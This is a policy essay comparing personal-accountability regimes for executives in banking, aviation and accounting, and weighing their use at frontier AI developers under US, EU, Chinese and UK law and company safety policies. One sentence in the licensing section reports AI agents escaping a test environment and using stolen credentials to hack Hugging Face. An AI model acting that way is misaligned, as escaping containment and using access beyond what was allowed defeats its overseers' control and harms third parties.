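Airline executives have faced much harsher penalties after fatal crashes, but under a different kind of law. On August 14, 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways took off from Larnaca with a cabin pressure switch in the wrong position. The crew lost consciousness as the air thinned, and the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

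Prosecutors in Cyprus charged the airline and four of its senior people, including the chairman and the chief executive, with manslaughter. The court dismissed the case in December 2011 because it saw no causal link between their actions and the deaths. Four months later a court in Greece, where the aircraft had crashed, convicted the chief executive, the head of flight operations, the former chief pilot and the chief engineer. Three of the four had also been defendants in Cyprus. The Greek court sentenced each man to ten years but left them free while they appealed.

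None of these charges depended on anyone being the accountable manager. Manslaughter law applies to anybody whose serious negligence kills someone, whether a surgeon, a lorry driver or a chief pilot. An accountable manager who knowingly runs an airline with too few maintenance planners breaks the duties of the role even if every aircraft lands safely, but there can be no manslaughter without a death. After a fatal crash, holding the title is not enough to make the manager guilty of manslaughter, because prosecutors still have to connect the deaths to that person's own negligence.

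Manslaughter law and the accountable-executive role can overlap, since a signed commitment to fund safety is useful evidence of what an executive should have done. But manslaughter law is a poor substitute for enforcing the role, because it severely punishes a careless executive after a fatal accident and misses the many who were just as careless but had no such accident. Just-culture policies, which protect people from punishment by their employers for honest mistakes, do not bind criminal courts.

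### When punishment deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a person who weighs up whether to break a rule will compare the gain with the expected punishment. On this view a punishment deters only if

probability of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose an executive can earn a £50,000 bonus for launching a system on time, but must skip a final round of tests to do it. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the launch goes badly and a regulator investigates. If one investigation in 15 ends in a penalty, as at the FCA between 2022 and 2024, the chance of a penalty is about 1.3%.

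The fine would be £120,000. The executive would lose much more if the penalty also ended their career and their next job paid, say, £500,000 a year less.

| What the executive would lose | Total | Expected cost at 1.3% | Probability needed to outweigh £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine only | £120,000 | £1,600 | 42% |
| The fine and one year of lost income | £620,000 | £8,300 | 8% |
| The fine and ten years of lost income | £5.12 million | £68,000 | 1% |

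A fine alone would deter this gamble only if regulators punished 42% of the executives who took it, and no regulator comes close to that. Losing ten years of income would deter it even if regulators punished only 1.3%, so nearly all the deterrence comes from the threat to an executive's career. The regime therefore has the least effect on executives who plan to retire next year, or whose employers and friends will overlook the penalty. It also means a ban matters far more than a fine, but the FCA's senior manager cases that closed between 2022 and 2024 produced no bans.

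All the numbers except the one in 15 are invented, and that one probably understates a guilty executive's chance of a penalty, because some of the 28 people whose cases the FCA dropped must have done nothing wrong. People also don't calculate like this when they are careless. Abarca did not weigh a fine against a bonus, but he did have to decide how much effort to put into checking a letter, and a manager who expects someone to examine that decision later is likely to put in more.

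An investigation can be costly even if it ends without a penalty. About a third of the FCA's 127 open enforcement operations of all kinds had lasted more than five years by March 2026, and few companies will appoint someone under investigation as chief executive. If an executive would lose £1 million in pay from missed jobs, a 20% chance of that is an expected loss of £200,000, four times the bonus.

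Only part of the £200,000 expected cost of an investigation encourages good behaviour, because a careful executive whose system fails anyway may also be investigated. If skipping the tests raises the chance of an investigation from 15% to 20%, it adds only £50,000 to the expected cost, which is exactly the value of the bonus. The executive faces the other £150,000 even if the tests are done. Long investigations that end without a finding therefore make senior roles less attractive without doing much to make the people in them more careful. Faster decisions, with more cases ending in a clear finding either way, would deter better and do less harm to innocent people.

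### Insurance and indemnity

A fine costs an executive even less if somebody else pays it. A company can indemnify an executive, meaning it promises to cover their losses. Most large companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays for legal defence and many civil claims.

A UK financial firm may not pay FCA fines imposed on its employees or directors, or insure against such fines, but it may insure their legal costs. In the United States, the SEC usually requires people who settle to promise not to claim their penalties from an insurer or their employer. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that a company could not indemnify its chief executive and finance chief for pay they had to return under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Indemnifying them would have made shareholders refund the money the officers had to return.

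These bans are right in principle, but a company can get round them by paying people more in advance. A slightly larger salary can cover a technology chief's small risk of an £80,000 fine, and nobody could prove that was the reason for it.

Insurance for legal costs is easier to defend. Contesting a long investigation can easily cost more than Abarca's fine. Without insurance, an innocent manager might settle because it was cheaper, and people without private wealth would be wise to refuse the job. Of the 30 senior managers' cases that the FCA closed, 28 ended without formal action, and those managers needed lawyers too. The insurance weakens deterrence only modestly, because executives can still lose their careers or go to prison.

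### Whether few cases mean that the rules work

Defenders of these regimes reply that a successful regime would punish few people, because executives who know they will be held responsible would behave well. Cary and Kerr's *Enforcement outlook* allows that the UK regime may be deterring misconduct, even though its ability to hold senior people to account is uncertain. Linklaters notes that the FCA relies mainly on firms to build accountability into the way they work.

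Most of the improvements banks reported, such as better handovers and clearer records, did not require fining anyone.

But the reply holds only if breaches are rare as well as punishments, and they are not. The FCA fined 16 firms in the year to March 2025 and seven the year after, for a total of about £301 million. Some of that misconduct was old or took place at firms with few senior managers. Even so, a firm that broke the rules under the SMCR normally had somebody responsible for preventing it. Either those people had taken reasonable steps, or the regulator could not prove that they hadn't, or it did not try. Only the first explanation would count in the regime's favour. The reply is weaker still in the United States, because when the SEC proves that an officer falsified the accounts, the officer has usually signed a false certificate too.

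Whenever the FCA or the PRA fines a firm, it could easily state, without naming anyone, which senior managers' responsibilities covered the breach and why it did or did not act against each. A manager may have asked for the tests and received false results, or the records may not show who was in charge. These are very different reasons for not acting, but at present both would appear in the statistics as a case closed with no formal action.

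## Laws and policies that already name someone responsible for AI

A UK bank that uses AI already has named people who answer for it, because the SMCR covers everything that happens in a senior manager's part of the business, including work done by AI. But most laws written for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, put every duty on the company. A few also require the company to make someone senior responsible for safety, but outside China, generally only the company faces penalties if that person does the job badly.

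### Banks that use AI

In 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked firms whether there should be a senior manager role for AI. Most firms that replied opposed it because they used AI in too many departments for one person to control it all, and thought the existing rules were enough. The regulators did not create the role, so the manager in charge of mortgage lending answers for an AI system that assesses borrowers, and the head of internal audit answers for one that picks transactions to check. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks regulators will probably focus on the chief operations function, which covers a bank's technology.

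This is a sensible default because a head of AI might know little about mortgages, and holding that person responsible would give the head of mortgage lending an excuse for not understanding the system that made the decisions.

The closest thing to an exception is a set of principles that the PRA issued in 2023 on managing the risk that a bank's models are wrong. They apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Under the principles, larger banks should give a senior manager overall responsibility for how the bank tests, approves and keeps track of its models. That manager is responsible for whether the testing is adequate, while the heads of the business areas are responsible for how they use the models.

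Suppose Tarn Bank, the fictional bank whose payments failed, buys an AI system to assess mortgage applications. The supplier updates it in March, and it starts rejecting applicants on parental leave because their recent income looks low. The head of mortgage lending is responsible for the lending decisions, the chief information officer for the technology, and the chief procurement officer for the supplier. The manager in charge of model risk is responsible for deciding whether the system must be retested after an update. Tarn's responsibilities map would lead an investigator to all four, which is much better than leading to nobody. But each could blame the other three, and the regulator would have to prove what each should have done about a fault that nobody at the bank introduced.

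#### What Parliament asked for

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, thought managers had too little guidance on that question. In January 2026, its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to explain how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance the FCA expects senior managers to have about their AI systems.

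The regulators replied in April. The Bank of England rejected the Committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the FCA pointed to a 2024 update explaining how the SMCR and its consumer rules apply to AI. The FCA also had a larger review under way.

#### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Mills reported on July 6, 2026, in the FCA's *The Mills Review*. The review finds that the regulatory framework, including the SMCR, "remains sound", according to a passage quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). The firms and other groups Mills consulted wanted to know how to apply the framework but did not want to change it.

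The Review describes five levels of AI autonomy. At the first, a person uses AI as a tool, and at the second, the person and the AI work together. At the third, the AI recommends and the person decides. At the fourth, the AI prepares an action for a person to authorise, and at the fifth, it acts within set limits while people monitor it. Most of the systems that retail firms have introduced so far are at the lower levels.

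Two of the Review's examples show why the higher levels are awkward for a named manager. At the fourth level, AI prepares the bank's reports to its regulators and a senior manager signs them off. That manager is in much the same position as a chief executive signing a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, except that there may be no junior accountant to ask what they knew. At the fifth level, AI monitors how customers are faring and decides how to respond, while a committee oversees the results. Each senior manager on the committee answers for their own contribution, but that contribution is hard to identify when the AI made the decision and the manager only watched.

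The Review accepts that a firm cannot simply say that a person remains "in the loop". The firm has to decide what it expects that person to do, what information they receive, when they can step in, and how it records their objections. This is good advice because approval can easily become a formality. An employee who authorises 400 AI decisions in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each. A senior manager who designed the job that way would struggle to present the approvals as a reasonable step.

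The regime works at the lower levels of autonomy, according to *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. Another law firm's briefing, CMS's *The Mills Review*, says it is still an open question how the reasonable steps test applies to systems that act on their own. Mills left that question for later. One of the seven recommendations in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks.

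#### Guidance since the Review

On October 19, 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), guidance that collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and from schemes in which firms try out AI with its help. The guidance covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and keeping services running, according to a Latham & Watkins article republished by LawFuel as *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to look harder at AI and advises firms to compare each of their uses of it with the FCA's examples.

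Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Examples are a reasonable way to explain a test that depends on circumstances, but they help least with the newest systems, because firms have had little time to develop any practice, good or bad.

On November 24 the regulator added a page about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. A manager who delegates to an AI agent therefore stays responsible, just as if they had delegated to a person. It is harder to say how many of the agent's actions the manager should check.

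The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also addresses technology providers and social media platforms. Most of these are not authorised financial firms, so they have no senior managers under the SMCR. At Tarn, the regulator could pursue four executives for failing to catch the faulty update, but could not pursue anyone at the company that wrote it.

The Treasury can partly close that gap by designating a supplier as a critical third party, which lets the regulators oversee the services it provides to financial firms. The Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and the Treasury replied that it expected to make its first decisions this year. Designation would put duties on the supplier as a company but would not make its executives senior managers.

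### State laws for AI developers

California's SB 1047, the most thorough attempt to give named people duties at AI developers, never became law. It would have covered models that used a very large amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, and designate senior personnel to make sure employees and contractors followed it. Every year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a statement of compliance for the state's Attorney General.

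This statement was more demanding than a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate in one respect, because the officer had to describe how they had verified compliance, including what they had read and which tests supported the statement. An officer who had only collected forms from subordinates reporting no problems would have had to admit it or lie. The officer also had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent serious harm even if everyone followed it.

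An earlier draft required the officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Opponents used this to argue that the bill would send AI developers to prison. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, removed the perjury clause in August 2024, leaving only civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. He said he objected because it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were, so the veto is weak evidence of whether he also objected to the signatures.

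In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which does not require developers to make a named person responsible. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it. Those practices may involve a responsible executive, a committee or something else.

SB 53 makes it harder for executives and directors to claim they didn't know about dangers. Large developers must let certain employees report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. However, the law sets no personal penalty for reading the reports and doing nothing.

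New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, much as SB 1047 had. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended version appears to have dropped that requirement too.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the New York Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The department already collects signed cybersecurity filings, so it would have experience to draw on if New York later required signatures from AI developers.

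Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, Rep. Trahan's office groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related frontier AI safety laws.

### Roles in the European code

The European Union gets closer to the SMCR's way of dividing responsibility. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a large scale, which it calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can show that it meets them. Developers that sign the safety chapter, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to assigning four kinds of responsibility:

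- Oversight goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to an independent body.
- Ownership of the risk goes to the executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- Support and monitoring go to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who may not also run research or product development.
- Assurance, meaning an independent check on whether the other arrangements work, goes to someone like the head of internal audit.

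The code also commits the company to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This resembles the aviation rule about an accountable manager's budget, except that the aviation rule gives the manager the authority to secure the money, while the code has the company promise to provide it.

The list's best feature is that it makes the head of research responsible for the risk. A safety executive who has to persuade the head of research to delay a model is like an airline's safety manager, who can ask but not decide. The separate monitoring role gives the board a second source of information.

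Each company describes how it allocates responsibility in the safety framework it gives to the EU's AI Office. But no regulator approves the people given that responsibility, and the code contains no penalties for them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the company pays those fines.

### Named officers in China

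China requires some companies to tell the government who is responsible for the security of their algorithms. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Generative AI services with similar influence must also register. When registering, a company must give the responsible person's contact details and describe how it manages algorithm security.

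China's 2023 rules on generative AI leave the penalties for many violations to the country's cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws, which allow regulators to fine the managers directly responsible as well as the company. For a serious breach of the privacy law, regulators can fine a manager up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and ban them from senior posts.

Regulators have used this power against top executives. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan over its handling of data, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. The case was about personal data and national security, not AI safety, but the same privacy law applies to AI companies.

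The registration form names the person the company has put in charge of algorithm security, but the privacy law punishes whoever was directly responsible for the violation, who may well be someone else. This protects a junior officer from taking the blame for a founder. After a violation, however, regulators have to work out who was responsible.

### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but several bills would regulate frontier developers. Of these, the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers senior staff in the most detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked on it.

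The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would assess, among other things, the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its safety framework. The phrase comes almost word for word from the audit clause of SB 1047. But SB 1047 also separately required the developer to designate those people, and the FRONTIER Act does not. It requires only "internal governance practices", as SB 53 does. An auditor could therefore report that nobody senior was in charge of the framework, and the developer might not have broken the law.

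The word "empowerment" is still useful because it gives the auditor a reason to ask whether the responsible executive can delay a release or get money for more testing, which a job title does not show. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, so a poor assessment could at least be embarrassing.

Under the bill, an outside lead auditor signs to certify the results of the audit. The very largest developers must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether their safety measures are adequate. Its lead assessor certifies that the report is accurate and complete, and that the organisation is qualified and free of conflicts of interest. Nobody at the developer signs anything comparable, whereas under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the executives sign as well as the auditor.

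The developer has to give the government the names of three points of contact. The first is responsible for receiving inquiries, not for safety.

The bill's ordinary fines fall on the developer, which it defines as an "entity". Under the bill's emergency powers, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and willfully violating such an order would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The office does not specify whether prosecutors could charge individuals, such as an executive who told staff to keep a model running in defiance of an order, or only the company. Even if they could charge individuals, an executive who carelessly let the danger develop would not have committed this crime without also willfully violating an order.

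Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text would have stopped states from adding requirements on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. That ban would probably have covered a state law requiring a chief executive to sign a developer's safety report. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised version is one of three major proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws.

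The second proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft. Its sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They have not announced a duty for individual executives, but they are still asking for comments on the text, so this would be an easy time to propose one.

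The third, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would approve a product, whereas UK regulators approve the person who runs the business. A law could require both kinds of approval, as aviation rules do.

A narrower bill could have harsher consequences. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. An operator might be one person, so some individuals could face prosecution for running an agent. A named-executive regime differs from ordinary liability because it assigns an executive a task in advance, and nothing in the proposal as Graham describes it does that at a developer.

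The table compares the texts that apply, or would apply, to developers.

| Text | Who has a named role | What that person does | Who pays, and the main maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Senior personnel; chief technology officer or above | Ensures staff follow the protocol; signs a yearly statement | Developer: 10% of the model's computing cost for a first harmful violation |
| SB 53 | Nobody | – | Developer: $1 million per violation |
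| RAISE Act, as amended | Apparently nobody | – | Developer: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | Executives and a board committee | Own, monitor, oversee or check the risk | Developer: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's registration rules | Algorithm security officer | Takes charge of algorithm security | Company, and responsible managers under related laws |
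| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Point of contact; outside auditor | Receives inquiries; signs the audit | Developer: $1 million per violation per day |

### Roles that companies created themselves

Some developers' own policies go further than the law requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the role in October 2024.

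Under the version of the policy published that month, the officer approves decisions to train or release models based on the safety assessments. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether it has enough resources, and reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Staff can report violations to the officer anonymously, and the officer must promptly tell the board about any that pose a material risk. Reports about the officer's own conduct can go to the board instead.

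Anthropic's policy is the closest thing at a frontier developer to a senior manager's statement of responsibilities, because it names a role, lists its duties and creates a record. However, only Anthropic can punish its officer for doing the job badly, and it can also change the officer's duties.

OpenAI divides the work differently under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership decides whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk, and a board committee oversees the process. The earlier version named the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designated, as the decision-maker. That gives the decision to a person who also controls the budget, as the aviation rules do.

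Google DeepMind has relied more on committees, including a council on the safety of advanced AI. A committee can give better advice than one officer but also make it less clear who will answer for the result. xAI said in its August 2025 risk management framework that it intended to designate "risk owners" for particular risks, which is weaker than designating them.

These policies are partly binding because SB 53 allows California to fine a large developer that does not comply with its own published framework. If the framework requires a particular officer to approve every release, and the company releases a model without that approval, it may have broken the law. But the company would pay the fine, not the officer, and a cautious lawyer might advise the company to leave the officer out of the next version of the framework.

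The White House has also preferred agreement to legislation. On September 29, 2026, it announced an industry accord together with an executive order on "super intelligence", and President Trump met AI executives the same day. An accord can record what companies have promised, and a chief executive who breaks a public promise to a president may face consequences. But it would take a law to make that executive liable to a fine or a ban.

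### The Online Safety Act

Parliament had already extended the idea from banks to technology companies. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media services, search engines and some other sites to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Managers can also be criminally liable under the Act in two ways.

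The first applies when Ofcom demands information from a company. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure it complies. If the company then commits an offence, such as knowingly sending Ofcom false information, the named manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

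This applies the SMCR's reasonable steps test to one small task. The task is well chosen, because a regulator that gets false answers can't enforce anything else. A manager who knows their name is on a reply also has a reason to read it before it goes out.

The second route came from a rebellion in January 2023, when nearly 50 Conservative MPs backed an amendment to jail executives whose companies failed to protect children, and the government gave way. Under the Act as passed, failing to protect children is not in itself a crime. Ofcom must first investigate and then order the company to take particular steps. If the company does not take them and has no reasonable excuse, it may commit an offence, and so may any officer who agreed to the failure, connived in it or let it happen through neglect.

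The order makes the executive's duty much clearer because Ofcom puts the required steps in writing. Nobody has to work out afterwards what a competent manager would have done. The disadvantage is that an executive whose company harms children before Ofcom issues an order commits no crime under this provision.

No prosecutor appears to have charged a senior manager by either route. The main duties are recent. Those on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on protecting children that July, and Ofcom takes months to investigate a company and issue an order. It has fined companies, including the message board 4chan, which it fined £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its demands for information. That is the sort of failure the first route covers. But 4chan is American and had already sued Ofcom in a US court. The threat of prosecution in Britain means little to a manager who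 never has to go there, and many of the largest AI developers are also American.

Larger companies with staff and customers in the UK have more to lose. In July 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving it inaccurate data about parental controls. Ofcom acted under older rules, which didn't let it require a named manager. Today it can require a company to name a manager responsible for the answer before the company gives it.

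The Act already covers some AI products, such as chatbots that search the web or let users share what they generate. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that people had made with its chatbot, Grok. The government has since announced that it will extend the Act to AI chatbots. The FCA welcomed this change in its reply to the Treasury Committee. If the existing offences applied to chatbots unchanged, Ofcom could require a chatbot's developer to name a senior manager, who could then be prosecuted over a false answer to Ofcom about the product's safety.

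## Whether the regimes could work at an AI developer

It is usually clear who runs a frontier developer and who decides when to release a model, so a law could easily name those people. Naming them would achieve little on its own, because the regimes in finance and aviation also depend on a settled standard of conduct, inspectors with legal powers and a regulator that can withhold permission. In late 2026, AI developers face only partial versions of these.

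### The case for personal duties

Most formal proposals borrow from the rules on accounts and banking. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, compares AI developers with public companies before 2002, because the developers report on their own products, gain from favourable reports and face no independent check. It proposes copying four parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. The comparison is sound on incentives but weaker on measurement. An auditor can confirm that $10 million is in a bank account, but two competent laboratories can test the same model for dangerous abilities and disagree.

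Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a role closer to that of a senior manager. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would require each large developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. The government would set minimum standards for the framework and send examiners to check it. But the penalties ARI describes fall on the developer, so the officer would be on record as responsible but would face no personal sanction.

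Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds lawsuits after the event inadequate for frontier AI and in some respects "actively perverse", and calls for government bodies or neutral experts who can investigate risks in advance. This is an argument for regulation in general, but it applies well to named executives, because their duties begin before anyone is hurt.

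Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI, makes the most direct case for holding AI executives personally accountable. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable, while one who releases a dangerous model risks nothing personally. He writes that his own liability at Nutrafol led him to look for dangers that were not on any checklist and to make sure problems reached him early. He would punish executives who knowingly release a seriously risky system, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems, but not those whose products fail despite proper care. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

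Tsetis's investments could bias him either way, since personal liability might slow his companies down or make customers trust them more. His only evidence is his own experience, though Australian bank executives similarly told researchers that they consulted their risk staff more often. The law he worked under was also harsher than the one he proposes. Under American food law, which covers supplements, an executive can be convicted of a minor offence without proof that they knew of the problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse.

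Others would prosecute chief executives. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wants prosecutors to charge the heads of AI companies when their products break the law. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, favours criminal liability partly because he distrusts the officials who would run a federal regulator and expects state prosecutors to do better. In 1980, Thompson rejected the idea of charging a chief executive for whatever a product does. Baker's version, criminal negligence, requires fault, but like the manslaughter cases against airline executives, it would mostly apply after a disaster.

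### The case against

The most serious objection is that nobody has settled what a careful AI executive should do. This is unsettled even in banking, where the SMCR is ten years old. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that lawyers wanted the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings. Frontier developers also know more about their systems than regulators do. By the time regulators understand a technology and finish writing a rule for it, the technology may have moved past what the rule was meant to cover (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). An executive could then face a penalty in 2028 for omitting a test in 2026 that nobody thought necessary at the time.

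Scapegoating is also a risk. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. The equivalent at an AI developer might be a safety officer who wrote the final report but had no power to delay the release. Naming a senior person in advance reduces this risk if that person has real authority, but increases it if the company can choose someone who doesn't.

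*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers avoiding the problem by judging the company as a whole. Under an Australian legal idea called systems intentionality, a court could treat a developer with a poor safety culture and inadequate testing as reckless, without finding any individual at fault. That spares junior staff, but shareholders again bear the cost.

Personal duties could also lead executives to conceal more. A bank has to keep accounts, but an AI developer can often avoid damaging evidence by not running a test. An executive who fears punishment for ignoring warnings may prefer a smaller evaluation team. The law would therefore have to require certain tests and reward candour about the results. ARI proposes that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, and that those who correct their own filing errors in good faith should be protected.

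The likely loss of talent is easier to exaggerate. Most UK banks told the PRA that the SMCR had not made any senior role hard to fill, although some had trouble recruiting, including when they sought technology specialists from outside finance. AI researchers are more like those specialists than like bankers, and many could move to a company or a research job without the legal exposure. The safety chief's post would probably lose the most candidates, especially if it came with liability and little control over computing or release dates. A chief executive's job at a frontier developer would still attract plenty of candidates.

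A small country acting alone is limited by the risk that developers will relocate. For example, a rule that applied only to companies based in Britain would give a developer a reason to leave. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers foreign companies that raise money from American investors, and an AI law could likewise cover anyone who sells a frontier model in a large market. An executive could still stay abroad to avoid prosecution. A developer could also withdraw from that market, but giving up American or European customers would cost it far more than filing a certificate.

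Another objection, made by the American Enterprise Institute during the debate over California's SB 1047, is that holding manufacturers responsible for what others do with a product discourages useful inventions as well as harmful ones. This argument is more persuasive against liability for every misuse than against a duty to run promised tests and read the results before release.

Some alternatives would leave executives out. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt into certification by private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects to developers choosing their own verifiers and would require them to buy liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing them would risk their own capital. Insurers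 would have a strong reason to check carefully, but they would pay only up to the policy limit, and an executive who cut the testing budget may never notice the premium.

### The conditions for a transfer

#### A licence that a regulator can withhold

A bank needs permission to take deposits, and an airline needs a certificate to sell tickets. Owners will replace an executive to keep that permission or certificate. Sarbanes-Oxley relies on similar but weaker pressure, since a company that stops filing certified reports will eventually lose its stock exchange listing.

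No federal law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, but the American government has started to act as if one did. ARI complained in August 2026 that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Blocking releases this way gives the government leverage over a developer without telling the developer's executives how to satisfy it. The leverage also isn't tied to any particular person, whereas an airline needs the regulator's approval to replace its accountable manager.

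Several proposals would make the power more regular. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to treat models like aircraft and to block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefer a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, according to an article in Lawfare. FINRA registers individual brokers and their supervisors and can bar them from the industry, so a close copy for AI would include part of a named-executive regime.

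A licence that covers only public release would come too late for some dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack Hugging Face, a marketplace for AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The licence would also have to cover models that a developer uses internally, as ARI's proposal does.

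#### A standard that gives "reasonable steps" content

Accountants have accounting rules, and an airline's maintenance schedule fixes the date of each inspection. The PRA sets no minimum list of reasonable steps, but a banker accused of neglect can point to detailed rules and to what other banks did. Frontier developers, by contrast, mostly have frameworks they wrote themselves and can rewrite.

Even a written threshold may leave room for disagreement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. If informed people with access to private data can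 disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, a regulator should hesitate to punish an executive for judging it wrongly.

Lawmakers are also unsure how soon to set standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which setting rules early may lock in bad policy but waiting may leave people unprotected. Congress's FRONTIER Act would not write technical standards into law. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate, as King explains in an article supporting the bill. ARI would instead have the government set minimum standards in five areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and never lower them.

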